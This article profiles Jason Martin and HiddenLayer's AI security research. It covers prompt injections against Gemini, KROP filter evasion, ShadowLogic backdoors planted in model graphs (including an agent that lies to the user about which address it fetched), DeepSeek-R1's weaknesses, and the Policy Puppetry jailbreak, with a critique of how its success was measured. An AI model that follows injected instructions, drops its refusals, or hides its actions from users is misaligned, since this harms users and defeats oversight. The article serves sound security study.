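# Jason Martin and HiddenLayer's research on universal jailbreaks of frontier models

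## Jason Martin, HiddenLayer and how models are taught to refuse

Jason Martin is a computer security researcher and the director of adversarial research at HiddenLayer, a company in Austin, Texas, that sells security software for AI systems. Adversarial researchers attack systems to find their weaknesses. Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to refuse harmful requests. Security researchers call an input a jailbreak if it makes a model produce something it was trained to refuse. In April 2025, Martin and three colleagues published Policy Puppetry, which they presented as a single prompting technique that got past the safety training of every major language model.

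Before he turned to chatbots, Martin worked at Intel on ways for computers to recognise their owners, and later on tricking image-recognition software. The image work explains much of his approach to language models.

### From stop signs to chatbots

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a photograph, the alteration can be too slight for a person to notice. In *ShapeShifter*, which Martin co-wrote, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) tried a cruder and more practical approach. They wanted to print stop signs that a driver would still recognise but that Faster R-CNN, a leading program for finding and labelling objects in pictures, would mistake for something else.

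The attack has to make the detector mislabel all of the several overlapping boxes it checks around the sign. A printed sign also has to work from many distances and angles and in changing light, so the team had a computer search for a pattern that kept working as it randomly resized, turned and moved the sign over different backgrounds. They altered only the red area, not the white lettering. In indoor photographs taken from 5 to 40 feet away, the detector labelled the more heavily altered version a person 87% of the time. The team assumed that the attacker had full access to the detector's internals, and left open whether the method would work without it.

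DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was worried about the same kind of failure. In announcing its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme, DARPA (2019) cited a case in which a self-driving car's software read an altered stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences guarded against particular known attacks, and GARD was meant to find defences that held against many kinds. In its programme description, quoted in Route Fifty's *DARPA outlines adversarial AI defense* (2019), the agency warned that effective defences might prove much harder to develop than new attacks.

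Intel announced in April 2020 that it and the Georgia Institute of Technology would lead one of the GARD teams, with Intel as prime contractor on a four-year, multimillion-dollar project. Martin, then a principal engineer at Intel Labs, was Intel's principal investigator. The team's first job was to improve object detection through what the announcement called spatial, temporal and semantic coherence. Roughly, this means that the parts of a real stop sign are in the right places, the sign does not turn into a person from one video frame to the next, and it stands somewhere a stop sign might plausibly stand. Checking for these properties can help reveal when an attacker has forced a false label on a detector. By 2022 Martin was leading Intel Labs' Secure Intelligence Team, and he was billed in that role for a conference talk listed on IN2P3's *Responsible AI* page.

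Several defences in his papers from these years worked only within limits. Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, built a tool for staging attacks inside a driving simulator, where a researcher can change the weather or the camera while keeping everything else the same. One defence they tried assumed that the background stayed still and masked it out, which also removed a hostile patch on a wall. This worked well until they let the camera move slightly, and then the patch stayed in the picture. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for network designs that resist attack better. They raised one network's accuracy under a standard set of attacks from 42.00% to 48.94% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This was a real gain, but the network still got more than half the attacked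 pictures wrong.

The last of the Intel papers, *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024), returned to attacks. The researchers printed six photographs, photographed the printouts with a phone and gave the resulting images to an image classifier, which identified five of the six correctly. When they changed each pixel by at most 4 steps on a scale of 255, too little for a person to see, it identified none. Six photographs is a small sample, but the result is evidence against the belief that printing and photographing an image removes such subtle changes. The researchers also report that the organisers of Black Hat, a large security conference, had been reluctant to accept talks on attacks against vision systems, since industry "hasn't cared much because it doesn't impact most of them".

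The same paper lists Martin's employer as HiddenLayer, with a footnote that he contributed while at Intel. Peng and colleagues still listed him at Intel in August 2023, so he changed jobs between then and November 2024.

The name is common, but the footnote also confirms that the Jason Martin of the Intel papers is the one at HiddenLayer. The patents fit this: Trea's *Jason Martin*, a patent database entry for an inventor in Beaverton, Oregon, lists patents from both Intel and HiddenLayer. Several of the Intel patents also name Cory Cornelius, his co-author on the stop sign research, or Micah Sheller, a colleague in federated learning, which lets several organisations train one model together without handing over their data. Martin also co-wrote *OpenFL* (2021), which describes Intel's open-source software for federated learning, first used by a group of hospitals and other healthcare organisations.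 The older patents cover topics such as logging in with a wearable device and storing biometric data safely.

For someone with this background, a chatbot is easier to attack in one way, because the attacker types directly into the model's input and doesn't have to account for a printer, a camera or the weather. It is harder in another, because the stop-sign attack used the detector's internals to work out which changes would help, and most companies with leading chatbots keep their models' internals secret. An outsider has to find a weakness by reasoning about how the developer trained the model and by trial and error.

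### HiddenLayer

HiddenLayer was founded in 2022. Its chief executive, Chris Sestito, and his co-founder James Ballard had both worked at Cylance, an antivirus company that used machine learning to recognise malicious software. In an episode of the podcast Genealogy of Cybersecurity, *Innovation Sandbox Winner, Hidden Layer, on ML System Attacks and MITRE Atlas*, Sestito discussed a 2019 attack that used adversarial machine learning against Cylance's product. So the founders, like Martin, knew about these attacks before chatbots made them a popular subject.

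According to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M*, the company's software checks models for tampering before a customer uses them and runs practice attacks against them. The software also monitors live systems for hostile inputs and attempts to steal the model. A newer product monitors AI agents that write and ship code.

On 2 September 2026 HiddenLayer (2026) announced that it had raised $100 million. Delta-v Capital led the round, and Morgan Stanley and Microsoft's venture fund, M12, took part. M12 had also co-led a $50 million round three years earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cybersecurity startup HiddenLayer raises $50M* (2023). SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* puts the company's total funding at more than $155 million. The company says that its annual recurring revenue grew more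 than tenfold in a year and that more than 50 new customers signed up for its platform. Sestito put that revenue in the tens of millions of dollars.

HiddenLayer's customers appear to include a developer of frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. In its press release, HiddenLayer wrote that it "supports a leading frontier model provider" in securing more than 700 million weekly users. It did not name the provider or describe the support, but SiliconANGLE counts the provider among the company's customers. HiddenLayer may be working for a company whose models its researchers attack in public. Microsoft, which also sells AI models, has a stake in HiddenLayer through M12.

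HiddenLayer has a commercial interest in this research because it publishes attacks on AI models and sells software that detects such attacks. The company is open about the connection. Its research team's web page, *Advancing the Science of AI Security*, describes the team's findings as advances that "power" the company's platform. This interest is a reason to look closely at broad claims, especially those that use words like "all" and "every", and at any suggestion that the remedy is a product of the kind HiddenLayer sells. It is no reason to think that an attack is fake, since others can try it for themselves.

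Martin also contributes to HiddenLayer's products. Patent Leaderboard's *Jason Martin* lists five US patents granted to the company between February and June 2025 that name him as an inventor. His colleague Kenneth Yeung is a co-inventor on four of them. Two of the five concern attacks hidden in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each written character. Two more cover ways to protect generative models with "sidecars", helper programs that run beside the main one. The fifth is about detecting attacks on privacy.

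### How a text predictor learns to refuse

A language model is first trained to predict text. Its developer feeds it an enormous amount of writing, split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model assigns a probability to each token that might come next, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. This training alone doesn't make the model useful to talk to. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because its training text includes many lists of questions.

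Alignment training comes after this first stage and teaches the model to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. The developer usually begins with written examples of good conversations, which get the model into the habit of answering. Next comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which rewards the model for answers that people prefer. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many thousands of these choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give any answer a score *r*. In the standard version the scores have to fit this rule:

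P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have the same score, the rule gives each an even chance of being preferred. If A scores two points higher, people should prefer it about 88% of the time. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely, with a penalty if the chatbot changes too much from its starting version. Some developers now get part of the feedback from another AI model that follows written principles. In either case, the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well, which can include wrong answers that people prefer.

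Models learn to refuse through the same process. The developer collects harmful requests and sets up the examples and scoring to favour declining them. The developer also has to include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, or the model will refuse those too. The resulting tendency to refuse is stored in the same parameters as the model's grammar and chemistry, not in a list of forbidden subjects that it looks up. The model refuses a new request if it is similar enough to those it learned to refuse in training, so it may not refuse a harmful request in an unfamiliar form. Defences for vision models can fail in a similar way when the camera moves.

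### Whose instructions count

Most businesses build applications on ready-made models instead of training their own (Fortune, 2024). Suppose a clinic builds a booking assistant this way. It writes a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message. In it, the clinic tells the model to book, move and cancel appointments and not to give medical advice. If a patient asks whether to take a second hay fever tablet, the assistant should decline and offer an appointment, although the same model in a general chatbot would probably have answered. The clinic wrote this rule itself, and the model had not seen it before.

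The model receives everything as one run of tokens: the system prompt, the patient's message, and any document or search result. Markers show where each part begins, but any part can contain text that looks like an order. Developers therefore train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks system instructions above user messages and tool output. They build examples in which the parts conflict and reward the model for obeying the higher-ranked one. If the patient writes that the clinic has changed its policy and the assistant may now advise on doses, a well-trained model keeps to the system prompt. It should still reply in Spanish if the patient asks, because nothing in the system prompt forbids that.

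A language model learns to rank its instructions in much the way it learns to refuse, and it follows that ranking with some probability that depends on how its input is written. This makes the ranking less firm than the word "hierarchy" can suggest. An ordinary computer enforces file permissions more strictly, because its code checks them every time a user tries to open someone else's files.

The clinic example also shows the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking, which people often confuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model follows as if it were a trusted instruction. If someone adds a line to a referral letter telling the assistant to move the patient to the front of the queue, and the assistant obeys, that is a prompt injection, even though moving appointments is part of its ordinary work and not something it was trained to refuse. A jailbreak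 gets a model to do something its maker trained it to refuse in any product, such as explaining to a patient how to forge a prescription. The patient who gets advice about hay fever tablets by inventing a change of policy has used a prompt injection but not a jailbreak.

An input can also do both, by posing as a trusted instruction to get forbidden content, and the terms are used loosely in such cases. Fortune's definition of prompt injection includes generating harmful content. HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* introduces Policy Puppetry as a "prompt injection technique" that gets past both the instruction hierarchy and the models' safety guardrails. Under the definitions here, it is also a jailbreak when it produces harmful content that a model was trained to refuse. The label matters because a test in which a model breaks a clinic's rule about tablets is little evidence of whether the same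 model would help someone make a weapon.

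## Four earlier studies: Gemini, KROP, ShadowLogic and DeepSeek-R1

In the year or so before Policy Puppetry, HiddenLayer published attacks on Google's Gemini chatbot, on the filters that screen prompts, on model files and on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Martin is a named author of KROP and the DeepSeek-R1 assessment, and of a follow-up to the Gemini study, but not of ShadowLogic, the study of model files.

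### Gemini and hidden instructions

HiddenLayer published the Gemini study, *New Google Gemini Vulnerability Enabling Profound Misuse*, in March 2024 without a named author. Kenneth Yeung, then an associate threat researcher at the company, explained it in Dark Reading's article *Google's Gemini AI Vulnerable to Content Manipulation*. Most of the tests used Gemini Pro, the middle of three model sizes.

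The team first tested whether Gemini would leak its system prompt. They wrote a short one that contained a secret passphrase and told the model never to reveal it. Gemini denied having a system prompt when they asked for it, but when they reworded the request, it printed a list of instructions that included the passphrase. A run of rare, meaningless tokens could also make it repeat its instructions, apparently because the model treated the run as the end of the user's turn.

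Gemini did leak the passphrase, but most of the other lines in the list it printed were not in the team's prompt. An attacker who didn't already know the prompt could not have told the true instructions from the invented ones. HiddenLayer attributed the leak to "inverse scaling", meaning that larger models are harder to train against every possible attack, but it did not check this by comparing models of different sizes. The simpler explanation is that Google had trained Gemini to refuse one wording of the request, and the synonym was too different from that wording to trigger a refusal.

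The team also got Gemini Pro to produce misleading content. It refused to write an article about the 2024 US presidential election with two invented candidates, a caveman and a cartoon minion, but wrote it once the team presented the request as fiction. Gemini Ultra, the largest model, explained how to hotwire a car when given a similar pretext.

For the last test, the researchers put instructions in a Google document and connected it to Gemini Advanced, the paid service, which could read a user's files. When the user asked what was in the document, Gemini asked for a password and then recited a poem about having stolen it. Researchers call this an indirect prompt injection because the instructions reach the model through a file. The demonstration didn't send the password anywhere, but HiddenLayer argued that a real attacker could have had it sent to them.

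HiddenLayer reported its findings to Google DeepMind. Google replied in SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks, injection via Workspace plugin* that it regularly attacks its own models and trains them to resist such inputs, that weaknesses like these are common across the industry, and that it had no evidence of anyone using them to harm Gemini users. It also stressed that the election article was fiction and said it was restricting what Gemini could say about elections. That point about the article is fair, since it described a contest between a caveman and a minion, which readers would not mistake for news. The test shows that Gemini's refusal depended on how the team framed the request, but not that Gemini would have written a believable false story about real candidates.

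Six months later, *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation* (Martin and Yeung, 2024) described further attacks using hidden instructions. Martin and Yeung sent themselves an email containing hidden text, which made Gemini's sidebar in Gmail warn them that their password was compromised and direct them to a fake reset page. In Google Slides, instructions in the speaker notes made Gemini replace the summary of a presentation with a poem built on a line from a 1980s pop song. In Google Drive, when a user asked for a summary of a document about bananas, a file shared from another account determined Gemini's answer.

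These results are more serious than the leaked passphrase, which an attacker gets by prompting the model directly. In the Gmail test, the user is the victim and has only asked an assistant about an email, and the attacker only needs to be able to send that email. Google nevertheless marked the report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and told Martin and Yeung that it already knew about the Slides problem. SecurityWeek also reported that Google planned no fixes.

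Google has since changed its approach. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* describes training its Gemini 2.5 models on hostile examples and adding other defences, including classifiers that look for injected instructions, the removal of suspicious links and requests for the user's confirmation. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that Google rewards outside researchers who find new indirect injections, the same kind of report it had declined to track in 2024. Gavish, who works on Google's security team for generative AI, writes that Gemini now ignores injected instructions much more reliably, but gives no success rates. He also says that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Neither post credits HiddenLayer's reports with the change.

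### KROP: a request that never names its object

Many applications filter each prompt for forbidden words or familiar attack phrases before it reaches the model. *Knowledge Return Oriented Prompting (KROP)* (Martin and Yeung, June 2024) described a way around such filters. An attacker can allude to something the model learned about in training and let the model work out what it is, so the forbidden words never appear in the text the filter reads. The paper gives Martin's address at HiddenLayer, so he had left Intel by then.

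HiddenLayer's blog version, *Boosting Security for AI*, gives a harmless example. If a filter blocks the words "Hello" and "World", a user can still ask which phrase beginners traditionally print in their first computer program, and the model will supply "Hello, World!" Blocking that question too would not help much, because the user could allude to the phrase in many other ways.

KROP takes its name from return-oriented programming, an older technique for attacking ordinary software. Modern computers often block code that an attacker has slipped into memory, so the attacker looks for short pieces of code already in the program that end in a "return" instruction, which hands control to another address. By supplying a chain of these addresses, the attacker can run the pieces, called gadgets, in an order the programmer never intended. In KROP, a gadget is an allusion to something in the model's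 training data, and the attacker strings several together into a complete request. In both techniques, the attacker brings in nothing that looks forbidden to a filter. But a piece of machine code does the same thing every time, whereas a model may misread an allusion or recognise the full request and refuse it.

Martin and Yeung demonstrated KROP in three ways. In the first, they tried to get DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, to draw Mickey Mouse smoking. GPT-4o, the chatbot that passes requests to the generator, refused when they asked directly. It complied when they alluded to the character and to smoking without naming either.

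Another demonstration used a sample application from LangChain, a popular toolkit for building software on language models. The application turns a user's questions into SQL database commands. As supplied, it would delete a table if asked, so the researchers added a rule to its system prompt forbidding this. The model then refused the plain request but deleted the table after the researchers alluded to a well-known xkcd comic about a boy whose name contains a deletion command. In the blog, HiddenLayer describes a variant in which the attacker uploads only the comic's first panel, and GPT-4o identifies the comic and supplies the rest.

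The remaining demonstration hides a standard prompt injection in a fill-in-the-blanks puzzle. The Mickey Mouse picture is the only jailbreak of the three, and it is a mild one.

Martin and Yeung call KROP "virtually undetectable" to most filters and alignment-based defences, but they support this with worked examples and report no success rates. They didn't test many prompts against several filters, and in the database example the defence was a single sentence they had written themselves. The examples show that the method can work, but not how often. It works for a general reason, so it probably isn't limited to these models.

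KROP is also limited because it hides the request but not the result. The picture still shows a mouse with a cigarette, and the database still receives a command to delete a table. To block such results, HiddenLayer advises developers to give a model only the access it needs, so that no prompt can make it delete a table without permission, and to have ordinary code fill in a fixed database query instead of letting the model write one.

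The blog doesn't include a response from OpenAI or LangChain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, groups KROP with synonym attacks, a simpler technique in which the attacker replaces a suspicious word with one of similar meaning. The reworded request that made Gemini leak its passphrase was a synonym attack.

### ShadowLogic: a backdoor in the model file

The Gemini attacks and the KROP demonstrations leave the model unchanged. *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024) showed how an attacker can modify a model to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

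To run a trained model, a computer needs its parameters, also called weights, and a list of operations to perform with them, such as multiplying the input by some numbers, adding others, and passing the result to the next step. This list is called the computational graph. Some file formats store it together with the weights, including ONNX, an open standard for moving models between programs. Anyone who can edit such a file can add operations to the graph. In ShadowLogic, the added operations form a branch that checks each input for the trigger and overrides the model's normal answer only if it finds one. The original weights stay unchanged, and the file contains no separate malicious program for a virus scanner to find.

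Wickens and colleagues tried this on three models. ResNet, an image classifier, labelled 11 test pictures normally, but labelled all 11 as a tench, a kind of fish, when the team added a red square to the corner. YOLO, which finds objects in video, stopped detecting a person whenever a cup was also in view. Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, responded to a trigger word with a fixed claim that it had been jailbroken. The claim was false, because the branch had only replaced the model's output and left its training to refuse harmful requests intact.

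A year later, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) demonstrated a real jailbreak in *ShadowLogic*. They used a finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusal in a language model depends largely on a single direction in its internal activity. The branch they added cancels that direction when the trigger appears. On a standard set of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and from 0% to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. The altered models took 1.2% longer to answer, too little for a user to notice.

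Wickens and colleagues also claimed that the backdoor "will persist across fine-tuning", which is further training to adapt a model to a particular task. There is a good reason to expect this, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights and leaves its list of operations alone. But they showed no test of it. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, supplied one ten months later, using a small image classifier that detects whether a picture contains a person. They compared ShadowLogic with a conventional backdoor, which they had trained into the weights with mislabelled pictures:

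| Model | Correct on ordinary pictures | Trigger works |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.77% | 36.16% |
| ShadowLogic | 76.77% | 100% |
| ShadowLogic, after fine-tuning | 77.43% | 100% |
| Conventional backdoor | 67.39% | 73.82% |
| Conventional backdoor, after fine-tuning | 77.32% | 35.68% |

The top row is the baseline. Even with no backdoor, the classifier gave the attacker's preferred answer on 36% of the pictures with a red square, through ordinary mistakes. Fine-tuning brought the conventional backdoor down to the same level, in effect removing it, but did not affect ShadowLogic. Schulz and colleagues say they did not test whether the same holds for language models, but call it "plausible".

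HiddenLayer overstated ShadowLogic's originality when it described it as a novel method that introduced a whole new class of vulnerabilities. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) had already shown that backdoors built into the structure of image models could survive retraining from scratch on new data. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, a 2025 Alan Turing Institute survey by Childress, Collyer and Knapp, cites other work in which researchers inserted a malicious sub-network after training. HiddenLayer's contribution was to show how easily this works in common file formats and to apply it to a language model. The survey mistakenly credits ShadowLogic with surviving full retraining on ImageNet, but neither HiddenLayer post reports such an experiment.

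In January 2026, HiddenLayer extended the attack to agents, models that act by calling tools such as a web browser or a database. In *Agentic ShadowLogic*, Divyanshu (2026) altered Phi-4, another Microsoft model, so that whenever it asked a tool to fetch a web page, the request went through a server that the attacker controlled. The server recorded the request and passed it on, and the user got the right page. The model's attempt to open a web address sets off the backdoor, so the user doesn't have to type a trigger. In another demonstration, the server added a hidden instruction to the page, and the model then gave the user the wrong answer about which address it had visited. The deception works on someone who sees only the conversation, but anyone who records the tool calls can see the false address.

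Unlike the attacks in the other three studies, ShadowLogic requires the attacker to change the model file and then get a victim to run the altered copy, for instance by uploading it to a public model library. Typing into a chatbot is not enough. Customers who use a model through its developer's own service are exposed only if someone has tampered with the developer's copy.

Schulz and colleagues told the ONNX team about the attack and report that they got no reply. They recommend that publishers sign the whole graph, not just the weights, so that any added operation would invalidate the signature. They also recommend that the industry keep a public register of signatures for trusted models. A signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, so if the publisher planted the backdoor, someone has to inspect the graph to find it. Divyanshu says that HiddenLayer's ModelScanner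 does this inspection and detects the attack. Childress and colleagues are less optimistic about inspection in general, and cite an experiment in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

Research on tampering with models continues. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, November 2026) reports on Lazarus, a method that makes small changes to a model, without retraining it, so that an agent carries out an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

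### DeepSeek-R1: the model and what comes with it

DeepSeek-R1 is an open-weight reasoning model. Anyone can download its trained parameters, which its maker cannot then recall, and it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Many businesses wanted to try it because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, charged $2.19 per million output tokens when OpenAI charged $60 for its rival model o1. On 30 January 2025, in *DeepSh\*t*, Martin, Stangl and colleagues (2025) advised businesses not to use R1 in any live product, even if they ran it on their own machines, until researchers had examined it further. Martin is the first of nine authors.

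The researchers found that R1 was vulnerable to jailbreaks up to two years old that most newer models resisted. They could also insert the special markers that separate R1's reasoning from the user's text, and so pass off their own words as the model's earlier thoughts or as the result of a tool it had never called. With forged thoughts, they got it to state that the sky isn't blue. R1 refused to say where Tiananmen Square is when they asked in English, but answered in Chinese. Sometimes it discussed a censored subject in its visible reasoning and then declined to answer. An ordinary coding question often sent it into a loop that ran until it timed out, which wastes money when a customer pays by the token.

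Martin and colleagues concluded that R1 was less secure than other modern models, but their evidence consists of screenshots and a list of the kinds of attack that worked. They give no success rates and tested no other model for comparison. Other tests from the same period offer some comparison. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* reports that Cisco researchers found DeepSeek blocked none of their harmful prompts, while GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. Infosecurity Magazine's *DeepSeek's Flagship AI Model Under Fire for Security Vulnerabilities* describes separate tests in which attacks on OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 27% of the time when the model ran alone, and never when the testers added fixed rules and markers around untrusted data. One of the researchers blamed R1's poor result on neglected safety training.

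To run R1, users had to switch on a setting that lets code from the model's online repository run on their computers. Martin and colleagues read the official code and found nothing overtly malicious, but warned that it could change at any moment. They found that the weights were in a format with no known flaw that would let a file run code when opened. Customers who used DeepSeek's own service instead had to send their data to the company. Axios' *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds* (2025) also reported that the security firm Wiz had that week found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing chat histories and secret keys.

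The study's legal discussion raises a question about training data but does not cover the terms of R1's licence. R1's responses sometimes named OpenAI as its developer, and the authors took this as a sign that DeepSeek had trained it on OpenAI's output. That is possible, but the responses are weak evidence, because the public web contains a lot of ChatGPT's output that any developer might collect by accident.

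The researchers believed that their approach would suit any new open-weight model, and this is right for the software findings. Any such model may come with code that its user has to trust, and any popular one attracts copies. A search for R1 on Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, already returned more than a thousand results, and an attacker could use ShadowLogic to tamper with a copy and hide it among them. R1's weakness against old jailbreaks and its censorship, however, come from how DeepSeek trained it. The exposed database matters only to people who used DeepSeek's service, and runaway reasoning is a risk with all reasoning models, open-weight or not.

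The post includes no response from DeepSeek, whose models appear again in the Policy Puppetry results of April 2025. Later DeepSeek models have had similar trouble. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that people can reuse a single attack string, unchanged, across many harmful requests. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can respond by retraining the model or blocking the string. DeepSeek can do that for its own service and its next release, but not for copies people have already downloaded.

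## Policy Puppetry: the 2025 claim of one jailbreak for every major model

Less than three months after the DeepSeek-R1 assessment, HiddenLayer made a much broader claim. On 24 April 2025, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) described a prompting technique called Policy Puppetry in *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. They said it could get practically any kind of harmful content out of all the leading models. Martin is the third of the four authors. The fourth, Kasimir Schulz, also worked on ShadowLogic.

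### A request written like a policy

Many programs read their settings from a configuration file, a short structured text that specifies what the program may and may not do. Language models are trained on many such files. McCauley and colleagues found that when a user's message resembles one, a model may treat it as policy and follow it, even where it contradicts the developer's system prompt, which should take priority under the instruction hierarchy.

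The researchers tried this on a medical chatbot whose system prompt required it to answer any request for medical advice with one fixed sentence, declining and referring the user to a medical adviser. After they sent a message in the policy style, the chatbot gave them a treatment plan for skin cancer. Like the invented change of policy in the clinic example, this is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because it overrode only the developer's rule.

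To get content that models refuse in any product, the team also wrote the harmful request into a fictional scene and encoded some of its wording. The policy text gives the request authority. Like KROP, the method relies on disguise, because the fiction makes the request look different from those the model learned to refuse.

McCauley and colleagues attribute the weakness to how developers train models on instructions and policies. This explanation fits their results, but they report no test of it. A test would compare responses to the same harmful requests with and without the policy format, and with and without the fiction, to measure how much each contributes.

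### Twenty-one models

The main results table covers 21 models from eight developers: six from OpenAI, five from Meta, three from Google, two each from Anthropic and DeepSeek, and one each from Microsoft, Mistral and Alibaba (Qwen). The team marks effectiveness as "yes" for every model, adding "with minor adjustments" for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those three are reasoning models, which McCauley and colleagues describe as "slightly more resilient". DeepSeek-R1 is also a reasoning model, but its result is a plain yes, which fits the earlier finding that it was vulnerable to old jailbreaks. Later in the post, the team calls the altered requests for o1 and Gemini 2.5 "quite a bit more complex", which makes the adjustments look less minor. Another version of the technique made many models print what appeared to be their system prompts, but it did not work on the more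 advanced reasoning models.

HiddenLayer calls an attack universal if it can draw any kind of harmful content from a given model, and transferable if it works on many models. The table is evidence that Policy Puppetry is transferable, but much weaker evidence that it is universal, because it has a single column for effectiveness and doesn't show which kinds of harm the team tried on which model. A model that explained how to make a drug but refused to help with a biological weapon could have the same "yes" in that column as a model that helped with both.

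The "single prompt" is a template the team published with a gap for the harmful request, so its text changes with the request, and the team had to change it further for three models. McCauley and colleagues write in their introduction that one prompt can work across "all of the major frontier AI models", but in the results they write that it works on "almost all models without any modifications", which is a fair description of 18 out of 21.

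The headlines used the stronger version of the claim. SecurityWeek's *All Major Gen-AI Models Vulnerable to ‘Policy Puppetry’ Prompt Injection Attack* mentions the adjustments in its text, and Tangermann wrote "nearly every" in the opening sentence of *Researchers Find Easy Way to Jailbreak Every Major AI*. Neither article quotes an outside researcher or any of the eight developers. McCauley and colleagues also include no response from the developers and do not mention warning them before publishing a working template.

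### How often does it work?

McCauley and colleagues don't define "effective" or report an attack success rate, the number of tries, or who or what judged the answers. They say that encoding the request gives "more consistent results" on harder targets, which suggests that the technique sometimes failed.

The number of tries matters because a chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a prompt works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it works at least once in *K* tries is:

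1 − (1 − p)^K

A prompt that works one time in five will succeed at least once in ten tries 89% of the time. With 20 tries on each of 21 models, it would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once on every model. A table showing success on every model could therefore come from a prompt that nearly always works or from one that usually fails. Both are dangerous because an attacker can also keep trying, but HiddenLayer's phrase "point-and-shoot approach" fits only the first kind.

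Repeating a harmful request can produce a harmful answer even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small model from Meta, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one answer per request, three automated judges found no successes. With 100 answers per request, a judge that assessed the content found at least one success for half the requests, and a rough check by hand put the share at about 42%. Before crediting a jailbreak with a success, researchers therefore have to compare it with the same number of attempts using the plain request. McCauley and colleagues report no such comparison.

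The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models and scored the answers with three judges. The first and simplest counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier trained on human preferences. The third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which checked whether an answer was a refusal and how specific and convincing it was. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, scored 96.0% with the first judge and 2.7% with Qwen3-30B. When the researchers read 50 answers selected from one of the models, they found that in 31 of them the model had simply translated the request back into English.

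Fictional framing also makes jailbreaks hard to judge. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, had a success rate of 66% with the refusal-phrase judge, 37.3% with Qwen3 and zero with the classifier. Nobody had checked Qwen3's accuracy in this setting, so its figures may be wrong. But the differences show that a success rate means little unless the researcher names the judge.

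Even established judges make many mistakes. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight judging methods on the same data. The one from HarmBench, a well-known jailbreak benchmark, had a precision of 52.68%, so nearly half the answers it counted as successful jailbreaks were not.

HiddenLayer's researchers published sample harmful outputs for seven of the 21 models, and readers of those samples can tell a real answer from a translated question. The samples don't show how the team counted vague, incomplete or wrong answers.

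### Tests by other researchers

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, ran HiddenLayer's published template as a point of comparison for attacks of their own. Their main targets were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models from OpenAI that reason about safety before they answer. OpenAI released both after HiddenLayer's post. The team used 1,883 harmful requests from five published sets and four automated judges. These are the average attack success rates across the judges:

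| Set of requests | 20b, plain request | 20b, Policy Puppetry | 120b, plain request | 120b, Policy Puppetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| AdvBench | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 2.8% |
| HarmBench | 2.2% | 28.5% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| CatQA | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| JBB-Behaviors | 1.0% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 10.9% |

The template worked on more than a quarter of the HarmBench requests and failed on nearly all the requests outside HarmBench. Over all 1,883 requests, the average success rate was about 8% for the smaller model and 9% for the larger. The judges disagreed here too, with their success rates for the larger model on HarmBench ranging from 11% to 38.5%.

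Chen and colleagues also tried the template on three smaller reasoning models, for which they report harm scores. These measure how specific and harmful an answer is, from 0% for a refusal to 100%, not the share of attacks that succeed. Depending on the set of requests, Policy Puppetry averaged 38% to 41% on a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1, 22% to 33% on Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and 16% to 24% on Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus. It never averaged more than 12% on the two OpenAI models.

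These results do not show that HiddenLayer's table was wrong. The table includes none of these five models, and OpenAI had months in which it could have trained gpt-oss against a public template. Chen and colleagues also did not tailor the template to each model, whereas HiddenLayer had to adjust its requests for o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the results count against HiddenLayer's statement that attackers can now use one approach on any model "even if they do not know what it is", because someone who pasted the template into gpt-oss would usually have got a refusal.

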